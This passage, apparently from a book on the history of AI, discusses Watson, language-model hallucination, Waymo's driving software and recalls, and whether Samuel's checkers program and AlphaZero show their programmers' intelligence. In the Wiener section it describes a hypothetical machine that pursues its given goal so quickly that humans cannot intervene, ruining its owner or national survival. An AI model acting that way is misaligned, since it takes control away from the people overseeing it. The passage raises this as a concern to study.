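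Watson's confidence in Toronto was only about 14%, with Chicago second at 11%, so on an ordinary clue it would not have buzzed in. It lost only $947. Its large lead and poor results in similar categories explain the small bet better than its low confidence in the answer, the reason given in Rashid's report, because contestants have to bet before they see the clue. Tesauro and colleagues name U.S. cities as one of the subjects in which Watson's expected accuracy was unusually low.

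Other errors were harder to excuse. Watson repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given, because it could not hear the other players. A critic in The New Atlantis noted that it also failed on a clue about Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, which joked that "he'd be easier to catch if you'd just name him!" The critic concluded that Watson could not process language in a very sophisticated way. That seems right for jokes and for clues with no useful keywords, but the Nixon example shows that it did more than match words.

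### Watson in medicine

DeepQA also did well on another set of factual questions after people adapted it. In 2008, IBM and Carnegie Mellon tried it on the government-backed competition for which PIQUANT had been built, and it got about 35% right at first. After they spent a few weeks adding components for the new questions and retraining the weights, it got more than 60% right. The older systems designed for that competition had scored below 50%.

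IBM next pursued a much more ambitious use for Watson, in medicine. In *Watson*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013) proposed a system that would give doctors evidence to support their decisions. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, reported that oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York were by then training Watson to recommend treatments for lung cancer. A separate project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began in 2013, cost more than $60 million and ended without meeting its goals.

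IBM sold Watson for Oncology, which suggested treatments for patients already diagnosed with cancer. Studies usually measured how often it agreed with doctors. At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, the doctors' choice was among the treatments it recommended or listed for consideration in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. In a South Korean study of colon cancer, its recommended treatments matched the doctors' choice only about half the time. Neither result shows that patients did better because of the advice. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and that the training had relied on a small number of hypothetical patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health data business for about $1 billion, after spending about $4 billion on it.

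IBM executives blamed a lack of data, which is plausible given how DeepQA learned. It trained on thousands of old Jeopardy! clues, each with one right answer. A cancer patient's record shows which treatment the patient received, but not what would have happened with another one. Doctors had to supply the training answers, so the system learned to agree with those particular doctors.

Medical evidence was also different from the evidence for Jeopardy! answers. Many texts mention where Cervantes worked, and DeepQA could add up the support from all of them. An important new drug trial may appear in only one paper, which ought to outweigh a hundred older ones. Medical questions were also harder to read. A Jeopardy! clue contains everything a contestant needs in one or two sentences, while a patient's history may be spread over years of abbreviated notes. DeepQA's design did not solve these problems,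 and winning Jeopardy! had given IBM little reason to think it would.

### One model instead of a pipeline

A language model can answer a *Jeopardy!* clue without any of DeepQA's six steps. It predicts the words that should follow the clue, using information stored in its weights during pretraining. Nobody has to write a scorer for dates or a program for rhymes, and the same model can translate the clue or write software. Many current systems can also search the web, but people don't have to design the search specifically for *Jeopardy!*.

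OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly answered 71% of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection from quiz websites, without looking anything up. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that the base version of its Kimi K2 model scored 85% on the same collection. DeepQA would have been right on roughly two-thirds of *Jeopardy!* clues in 2010 if it had answered every one.

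This is only a loose comparison. Watson was never tested on TriviaQA, which dates from 2017 and has questions that are plainer than *Jeopardy!* clues. A language model's training data may also have included some of the questions and answers. Testing modern models on old *Jeopardy!* clues wouldn't solve that problem, because fans have put thousands of games online. By contrast, IBM tested DeepQA on clues that it had kept out of the system's development.

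Language models have had more trouble knowing when not to answer, a skill Watson needed for the buzzer. In 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because they were difficult for an earlier model. The last column below shows what each model would have scored under *Jeopardy!* rules on 100 clues worth $100 each.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | *Jeopardy!* score |
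|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −$5,100 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −$400 |

The newer model got slightly fewer answers right but would have lost far less money. OpenAI has released much stronger models since then, so these scores don't show what the best systems know now. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which discusses these results, argues that most tests encourage models to guess, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank. It proposes taking off points for wrong answers, as *Jeopardy!* does.

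## How do driverless cars drive, and how much of that is written by programmers?

Deep Blue received the exact position of every chess piece, and Watson received each clue as text. A driverless car has to work out from its sensors what is on the road, then choose a speed and direction many times a second while everything around it moves. Engineers have usually divided the job into six parts:

1. Sense. Cameras record shape and colour, radar measures speed, and lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away.
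2. Locate. Software works out where the car is, often to within several centimetres.
3. Recognise. It picks out cars, people, cones, signs and traffic lights.
4. Predict. It estimates where each of them will be over the next few seconds.
5. Plan. It chooses a path and a speed.
6. Control. It turns the plan into movements of the steering, motor and brakes.

| Part | What programmers once wrote | What networks now learn from data |
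|---|---|---|
| Sense | Formulas that turn signals into distances and speeds | Relatively little |
| Locate | Formulas for combining measurements and matching them to a map | Which landmarks to match, and parts of the map |
| Recognise | Rules about edges, shapes and sizes | Nearly all of it, from pictures and laser scans |
| Predict | An assumption that others will keep their speed and lane | Likely paths, from recordings of traffic |
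| Plan | Rules for each situation, and a formula for scoring paths | Which paths to consider, and often how to score them |
| Control | Equations for how the car moves | Relatively little |

Hand-written methods work well for locating the car. Suppose its last position and steering put it 40 cm right of the lane's centre, with a typical error of 20 cm, while the camera puts it 10 cm right, with a typical error of 10 cm. The standard method weights each estimate by one over the square of its error, so the camera counts four times as much. The combined estimate is (40 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 16 cm, with a typical error of about 9 cm, which is smaller than the error of either estimate alone. Rudolf Kalman published a general version for moving systems in 1960, and engineers still use it.

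Hand-written rules worked badly for recognition because people can't explain how they spot a pedestrian under an umbrella or tell an "8" from a "B".

### From a proposal to the desert races

In an essay of the late 1960s, McCarthy proposed a car that would drive itself using a television camera with roughly a human driver's view. The passenger would type in a destination and could later tell the car to stop at a restaurant. By 1974 he was asking that such cars drive more safely than the best human drivers. In 1979, a robot cart at his Stanford laboratory took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

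Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, got much further with software that examined only small parts of each picture. It modelled the road's curve and the vehicle's motion, used the model to predict where the lane markings should appear in the next picture, and checked small windows around those places. It then corrected the model by a method like Kalman's. People had written almost all of the software's information about roads. In 1987 his van drove itself at 96 km/h on an empty stretch of autobahn. In 1995 a Mercedes saloon with his system travelled more than 1,600 km from Munich to Denmark, driving itself for about 95% of the way.

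Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, tried the opposite approach. His network ALVINN, which he described in 1989, took in a coarse picture of the road and put out a steering direction. Nobody programmed it to recognize lane markings. Pomerleau trained the first version on computer-drawn roads, and later versions learned in about five minutes from watching a person drive. One later version had 960 inputs, one for each point of a 30-by-32 picture, four or five middle units, and 30 outputs for different steering angles, for a total of at most about 5,000 weights.

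ALVINN had a problem that still affects systems trained by imitation. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of getting back to it. A small steering error puts the car in a position for which the network has seen few examples, so it is likely to make a bigger error. Pomerleau shifted and rotated the recorded pictures so that the car appeared to have drifted, and calculated the steering that would bring it back. The network learned to recover from these added examples, but a person had to notice that the recordings lacked them.

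An IBM 704 could have run a network of that size once every second or two, assuming each weight took ten times as long as an addition. That might have been fast enough to drive at walking pace, if anyone in 1959 had had the training method and a vehicle that could carry the computer.

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, then held three races for cars without drivers.

| Year | Course | Finalists | Finished | Best result |
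|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, 7.4 miles |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | Stanford's Stanley, just under 7 hours |
| 2007 | About 60 miles of mock city streets with traffic | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon's Boss, just over 4 hours |

At the pace of Moore's law, chips would have improved by a factor of about 1.7 in the 19 months between the first two races, yet all but one of the 2005 finalists went further than the best car of 2004. The courses weren't identical, and the teams had learned from failure, though that counts as an improvement in method. Stanley's lasers could tell smooth ground from rough only at short range, so its software used the ground they identified as smooth to learn what drivable desert looked like, then looked for similar ground further ahead in the camera image. It kept relearning as the light and surface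 changed.

In the 2007 race, cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed. Engineers from both teams later found that each car had failed to predict what the other would do, and that the cars' planning had given too much weight to lane boundaries and too little to the distance to other vehicles.

### A current system

Google started its driverless car project in 2009 with people from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In 2020, Waymo opened a service to the public near Phoenix using cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Its newest cars have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

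Waymo described its driving software in December 2025. One network combines the signals from all the sensors and reacts quickly. A second, slower network started as a version of Gemini, Google's language model, which Waymo trained further on its own driving data. It is meant for rare scenes that call for general knowledge. In Waymo's example, a car is burning beside a lane that is physically clear, but a sensible driver would turn round. Both networks feed a third, which predicts what other road users will do, draws a map of the lanes and proposes paths. These models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. A separate layer of software checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

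Waymo's researchers had reported earlier that year on transformers trained for prediction and planning with 500,000 hours of driving. Errors fell steadily as compute increased, much as they do for language models. The best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data, measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute is proportional to model size times data, a hundredfold increase is best used to train a model about 16 times as large on about six times as much driving. A critic who thinks progress comes from size can fairly cite this result, though the transformer itself dates from 2017.

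An end-to-end model goes further and replaces the six parts with a single network, which turns camera images into a path or steering commands, as ALVINN did. Training adjusts the whole network at once. Tesla said in 2024 that such a network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in its driver-assistance software. Waymo built an experimental end-to-end model, EMMA, which writes its planned path as text. EMMA used only cameras, could consider only a few images at a time, and needed a lot of computation. Waymo's cars use a compromise between separate parts and an end-to-end model. Training can adjust all its networks together, but the networks also produce lists of objects and lanes that other software can check.

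The argument for end-to-end training is that reducing a scene to a fixed list of objects loses information. A person on the kerb becomes a box labelled "pedestrian", and the label omits the glance over the shoulder that showed they were about to cross. The argument against it is that when the car makes a mistake, engineers can't easily tell whether it failed to detect something or detected it and responded badly.

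Imitation alone has also proved insufficient. In 2018 Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky (of the 2012 image network) and Abhijit Ogale, at Waymo, trained a network on 30 million examples of human driving and found that it couldn't handle complex situations. ALVINN had the same problem with far less data. The Waymo researchers got better results by adding artificial drifts and collisions to the examples and penalising the network for the collisions.

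Engineers use simulation to test the software in situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road. They replay a recorded drive with changes, such as a cyclist who sets off a second earlier, and see how the software responds. In February 2026 Waymo announced a model that generates camera and lidar signals for scenes its cars have never encountered, including a tornado. A simulator can only test situations that a person has thought of or a program has generated, and its traffic has to behave realistically for the tests to be useful.

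### What people still write

People still decide which cities and roads the cars may use and in what weather. Waymo maps an area in detail before offering rides there, so its cars start with a map of the lanes, kerbs and signs and look for differences from it. If the software can't interpret a scene, the car can contact a person at a remote centre, who may confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way round. Waymo says these assistants advise the car but don't steer it.

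Safety rules can also be written as formulas. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, published one in 2017 for the gap a car must keep from the car in front. Ignoring any acceleration before the rear car starts to brake, it is

d = vt + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's response time, b is the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and B is the hardest braking the front car might do. If both are doing 30 metres a second, about 67 mph, and t is half a second, b is 5 and B is 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be 15 + 90 − 56 = 49 metres. No data can talk the car out of this rule, but the rule relies on a recognition network to find the car in front.

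A Waymo recall involving school buses shows how a written instruction can go wrong when another part of the software changes, even if the instruction itself stays the same. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company had designed its software to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking it, so the car drove on. Police issued 12 citations, and nobody was hit.

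By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated every car to give priority to waiting for stopped school buses. But NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into cars passing those buses, and most of the violations had come after the update, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

In another case, Waymo's cars detected the danger but could fail to stop. On faster roads, they could slow down for a flooded lane that might be impassable and then keep going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Until Waymo had a better solution, its staff compensated for this flaw in the software by tightening the weather limits and updating the maps to keep the cars away from flooded roads.

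### The safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, including 92 million in Phoenix and 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes a company statement that there were 841 fewer crashes with any injury, also an 82% reduction.

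Such a comparison starts with a human crash rate. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues divided police-reported crashes by miles driven by people, using the same types of vehicle and road and the same places as Waymo's service. Multiplying the human rate by Waymo's mileage gives the expected number of crashes. A reduction of 841 injury crashes, or 82%, implies that about 1,025 were expected and about 185 happened. That is 3.8 per million miles for people and 0.7 for Waymo. The count includes crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

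Matching the benchmark to the type of road matters because city streets have more crashes per mile than rural motorways, and a careless choice could create a large difference or hide one. Police never hear about some human drivers' crashes, while Waymo must report its own to the regulator, so unadjusted figures would tend to make Waymo look worse than it is.

The company chose the method and publishes the results itself, but an outside study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The two studies differ in mileage and in the crashes they count, so the gap between 68% and 82% doesn't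 show that either is wrong.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles of average driving, too few for a reliable comparison. The average driver is also an easier standard than McCarthy's, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. But there is strong evidence that, on city streets, these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

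It is much weaker evidence about freeways. In March 2026, Waymo described its human benchmarks as rates for surface streets, meaning ordinary roads, and its freeway service had begun only in 2025.

### Thirteen cars, then eleven

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and then resumed it. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. A passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge.

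In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. By the end of June, Waymo had updated all 3,871 affected cars to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be in one. It also arranged to track planned closures and to give remote assistants more ability to help.

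Waymo's cars went back on the freeways on 25 June. Eight more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones, according to the recall filing (cited in Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026).

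California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's motor vehicle department cited the cars' repeated entry into places where people were working, despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which Rivers writes apparently covered its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, where Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries. The second followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

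### A rule, an example or a grasp of the situation?

Waymo doesn't publish its planning software, but a simple invented planner shows why "failed to recognise" and "wrongly ranked" are hard to tell apart. The planner gives each path a score and picks the path with the lowest. A lane that may be closed adds a penalty of 20 multiplied by the estimated chance that it is closed, here 20%.

| | Stay beside a merging truck | Drive between the cones |
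|---|---|---|
| Cost of nearby traffic | 6 | 1 |
| Cost of a closed lane | 0 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

The planner chooses the path between the cones. If better recognition raised the estimated chance of a closure to 90%, the cost of the second path would be 19 and the car would stay in its lane. Raising the penalty to 50 instead would also keep the car in its lane, since the second path would then cost 11. But if the estimate fell to 5% at the next closure, that path would cost only 3.5, and the car would go through the cones again. A high enough penalty would keep the car out even then, but it would also make the car brake or swerve for every stray cone.

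A missing rule is therefore the least likely explanation. Waymo's account implies that the software already treated construction zones as something to avoid, and the company strengthened this behavior in June without ending the problem. A lack of training examples is more plausible. Waymo's cars must have passed many roadworks, and after May the engineers had 13 recordings of this exact mistake, but closures vary in their cones, lighting and lane layout, so a network can learn hundreds of them and still misjudge the next. If that is the whole explanation, more varied examples should make the failures steadily rarer, including in closures unlike any in the training data.

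Drivers can handle an arrangement of cones they haven't seen before because they know that people put cones out for a reason, that there may be workers or a hole in the road behind them, and that a gap between two cones doesn't mean they should drive through it. They also know that an officer hidden by a passing lorry is still there. Waymo's decision to add a language model for scenes like the burning car suggests that its engineers also think driving examples alone aren't enough. Whether a better model of the situation would amount to understanding is a philosophical question, but it would make different predictions about an unusual road closure, and engineers can test those.

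A sceptic will point out that people did the learning. After April, they reviewed the events, worked out the causes, rewrote the priorities and decided when the cars could return. A new human driver could have learned the same correction from one sentence, and in 1958 McCarthy wanted his advice taker to learn in that way. The cars also make the same mistakes, because they all run the same software. Seven human drivers would be very unlikely to enter the same roadworks on one day unless the signs were at fault.

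An engineer would reply that shared software also lets a successful correction reach every car within days, whereas each new generation of drivers has to learn not to text at the wheel. On this view, a car needs to be safe but doesn't need to know what a cone is for. The injury figures support that argument on city streets. The evidence is weaker on freeways, where three rounds of corrections failed to stop the incidents. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fourth and keeping its cars off the freeway in the meantime.

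## When a program outplays its author, whose intelligence is at work?

The programmer argument credits any intelligence a program shows to the people who wrote it, just as Waymo has to answer for a car that drives into roadworks because its engineers built and trained the software. Ada Lovelace expressed a similar idea in the 1840s, when she wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She thought it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

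A defender could argue that the intelligence is the programmer's, because a computer only carries out instructions and people wrote all of them. When a program makes a good move, the move follows from its instructions and the position on the board, just as the answer to a sum follows from the rules of arithmetic. The machine adds speed and accuracy, but a pocket calculator has both, and nobody thinks it is clever. On this view, learning changes nothing, because people wrote the instructions for learning too. Burck reached the same conclusion in 1964, writing that a machine's performance depends on "the intelligence or even genius of its preceptor".

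In his Communications of the ACM column, Parnas described a box that Robert Dupchak, a graduate student, built around 1964 to play penny matching. In the usual version of the game, two players secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Nobody can gain an edge over a player who chooses at random, but people are bad at being random. The box stored its opponent's past choices and predicted the next one on the assumption that patterns would repeat. It beat Parnas and his fellow students consistently, so they thought it must be very intelligent. Parnas came to believe that the intelligence was Dupchak's, not the box's. He wrote that anyone who knew what was inside would defeat it by working out its next prediction and doing the opposite.

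He was surely right about the box. But the evidence that Dupchak's machine had no intelligence is how simple its method was and how easily someone who knew the method could win, not Dupchak's own intelligence. Samuel's checkers program, by contrast, beat him even though he knew everything inside it.

### Turing's reply to Lovelace

Alan Turing answered Lovelace in 1950. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark described the machine she knew about and doesn't show that nobody could ever build one that learns. He also considered two stronger versions of her objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing doubted that people could either, since a person's original work may just be what grew from their teaching or from well-known principles. The second was that a machine can never surprise us. Turing said that machines often surprised him,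 usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do.

Surprise is weak evidence, because dice and the weather surprise people too. Turing's better point was that people who know a fact don't necessarily know everything that follows from it. Anyone who has learned the rules of chess has all the information needed to determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. So a result can follow from what the programmer wrote even if finding it was most of the work.

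Turing also proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. He acknowledged that a machine that learns might seem paradoxical, because its rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that some rules stay fixed and govern how the others change, and he compared this with the Constitution of the United States.

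Several researchers of the early 1950s hoped for the same thing. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) finds that pattern-recognition researchers often justified machine learning by its apparent capacity for "originality".

### How Samuel's program learned

The 1959 checkers program searched at least three plies ahead, and further when a capture was pending. It scored the positions it reached and chose its move by minimax, as the chess programs did. Samuel gave it two ways of learning.

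Samuel's simpler learning method was to store positions along with their scores. Suppose the program searches three plies ahead from some position and stores the resulting score. If the same position turns up at the end of a three-ply search in a later game, the program uses the stored score, so it has in effect looked six plies ahead. If it stores that result too, it could in effect look nine plies ahead in a third game. The program kept about 53,000 positions on magnetic tape and discarded those it rarely used. It learned to open well and to recognise most winning and losing endings early, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that improving the middle game would take at least twenty times as many positions, and he rated this version as a better-than-average novice.

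Storing positions didn't work until Samuel supplied what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, nearly every move led to a position the program had stored as a win, so the scores didn't favor moves that made progress. He had the program reduce a score slightly for every ply between the current position and the position the score came from, so that quick wins scored higher than slow ones.

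The other way of learning changed the scoring formula. Samuel listed 38 features of a position, such as mobility and control of the centre, and the program used 16 of them at a time, each with its own weight. At each turn, the program compared the score its formula had given the position one turn earlier with the score it now got by looking ahead. The newer score was usually more reliable because it was based on more of the game.

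In an invented example, mobility contributed +3 to the earlier score and control of the centre contributed −1, for a total of +2. The look-ahead score a turn later was +6, so the formula had been too pessimistic. Mobility had pushed the score in the right direction and control of the centre in the wrong one. For each feature, the program kept a running average that counted +1 each time the feature was right and −1 each time it was wrong. If mobility had an average of 0.5 and the new result counted for one-sixteenth, the average would rise to 0.5 + (1 − 0.5)/16, or about 0.53. Features with the best records got the largest weights. If a feature was wrong more often than right, the program reversed its sign, and if it repeatedly ranked last, the program replaced it with one in reserve.

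For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Only Alpha adjusted its formula during a game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. After Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of what was probably a dead end. Learning was erratic at first. At least 20 features ranked first at some point in the first 28 games, partly because when the opponent made bad moves, the program adjusted its formula as if it had been too pessimistic. Samuel had to make several repairs before learning became stable.

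This program became better than its author in eight or ten hours, but its openings stayed weak. After 28 games, the learned formula still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner.

Samuel had supplied the rules, the features, the value of a piece and the goal. If he had reversed the sign on the piece count, he wrote, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. But he didn't know the right weights for the other features, or even whether some of them were good or bad. He wanted the program to invent its own features, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to do that. The program also lacked some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use, because he couldn't define them well enough to program them.

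### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought that programs like this refuted the view that a machine can't be original. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His example was the checkers machines, which could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, a little longer than Samuel had reported. People who had played against the machines told Wiener that the machines showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy.

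Wiener was more worried than impressed, because a fast machine could carry out a strategy before anyone understood it, and by then it might be too late to intervene. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival.

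Samuel replied in *Science* that September. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel could consistently believe both that his program had surpassed him and that nothing had come out that he hadn't put in, because for him "put in" included everything that followed from his rules for learning. Someone can write a short program that prints the thousandth digit of π without knowing what that digit is. The digit follows from the instructions, but the programmer still has to learn it from the machine. Samuel put skill at checkers into his program in roughly this sense. In a draft epilogue to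 his checkers papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he called the program's improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the procedure.

Samuel's claim is hard to refute on this reading, but it does little to settle who deserves credit. If everything that follows from the instructions counts as put in, then no move, however brilliant, could count against the claim. A person's skill at checkers also follows from something, such as genes, teachers and practice. Samuel anticipated this objection, and wrote that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. According to Burck, Newell and Simon accepted something like the second option, since they considered people no more or less determinate than computers because genes program them at birth.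 The difference Samuel drew between a person and his program therefore depended on free will, which studying checkers can't settle.

Samuel and Wiener were also partly addressing different questions. Samuel cared about who was to blame, and still did two decades later, when he wrote in comments on an older essay by Wiener that people who shared Wiener's later fears were "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981). That is a good position on blame, and a company shouldn't be able to excuse an accident by saying that its software learned the behavior. But it doesn't answer Wiener's worry about control, because the bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked for.

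### AlphaZero

Samuel's list of features gives the programmer argument something to hold on to. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had no such list. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of a game and had it play against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and puts out two things: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights start out random, so at first this advice is worthless. Training repeats four steps:

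1. Search from the current position. The program follows 800 lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have scored well so far and that it has tried least. When a line reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the program averages that score into every move that led there.
2. Play a move, usually one of those that the search visited most.
3. At the end of the game, record the result.
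4. Adjust the weights so that the network's estimates come closer to the actual result, and its probabilities come closer to the proportions in which the search visited the moves.

Apart from a small penalty for large weights, the error that training reduces is

(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …)

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, each p is the probability the network gave a move, and each π is that move's share of the visits. Suppose the network estimated 0.2 and the program went on to win. The first part of the error is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Suppose also that there were three legal moves, to which the network gave 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search visited them 200, 560 and 40 times, or 25%, 70% and 5%. The second part is about 1.09. It would fall to 0.75, the lowest possible value for those visits, if the network had given the search's percentages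 itself.

The search usually finds better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead. Training teaches the network to suggest those moves immediately, so the next search starts from better suggestions and can find even better moves. Samuel used a similar idea when he made his formula's score for a position closer to the score from looking ahead.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of three games and then played 100-game matches against a leading program in each.

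| Game | Training time | Practice games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The hours are misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were producing practice games at once. Someone who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. Samuel could fairly have called this training another triumph of brute speed. During the match, AlphaZero clearly didn't win by looking at more moves, since it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. But it did far more arithmetic on each position, so these figures don't show that it used less computing power. A different match format might also have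 changed the score, because each side had exactly one minute a move and Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions.

### "The search and the rules were built in"

A sceptic can object that AlphaZero did not start from nothing. People programmed the rules, the search and a network whose layout matched the board. They also decided when to stop a very long game, and set the amount of random experimentation according to the usual number of legal moves in each game. Silver and colleagues list all of these except the search under "domain knowledge", and say AlphaZero was given no other knowledge of that kind.

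The rules are the weakest part of this objection. Every human beginner is given them too, and nobody credits a grandmaster's games to whoever taught the grandmaster to play. The search is a stronger part, since AlphaZero could not have improved without it. But AlphaZero had the same search and rules when it started training and played more or less at random. Nine hours later it could beat Stockfish, and only the network's weights, which nobody had written, had changed. Earlier chess programs that used a similar search without such a network were also much weaker than conventional programs.

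The search didn't contain expertise in any particular game, either. The same program, with almost the same settings, learned chess, shogi and Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that no scientist managed to write successful rules of thumb for it, and programs therefore had to learn from records of games or from self-play.

A programmer might supply a program's moves, its knowledge of what makes a move good, or a procedure for acquiring that knowledge. Deep Blue, with its opening book and thousands of evaluation terms, got much more of its chess knowledge from people than AlphaZero did.

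| Program | Moves | Knowledge of good play | Procedure for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | The prepared openings | Most of it, though records of master games helped to set some values | No procedure for learning from its own games; people corrected its mistakes |
| Samuel's program | None | The value of pieces and a list of features, but not the other weights | Yes |
| AlphaZero | None | None beyond the rules and a few settings | Yes |

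The programmer argument works well for Deep Blue's knowledge of chess. It works for about half of what Samuel's program had learned to use, since he chose the features and the program found their weights. For AlphaZero it works only for the learning procedure, which was a considerable achievement in computer science. Samuel believed that people had to understand more than a machine to make it intelligent. AlphaZero's designers did need to understand learning, which AlphaZero did not understand at all, but they did not need to understand chess better than it did.

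### The teacher and the pupil

Samuel and the AlphaZero team can be compared to good teachers whose pupils surpassed them. When a coach's former student becomes world champion, the coach deserves some credit, but the student holds the title. The coach may not be able to explain the student's best moves, much less find them.

The comparison is flawed because a coach doesn't make the student's brain. The student can already learn, whereas people designed every part of AlphaZero that did the learning. Its designers are therefore in some ways more like parents, or like evolution, which Turing compared to trying out different child machines and keeping the best. Nobody credits evolution with Kasparov's moves, but a defender of the programmer argument could answer that DeepMind's researchers, unlike evolution, are intelligent.

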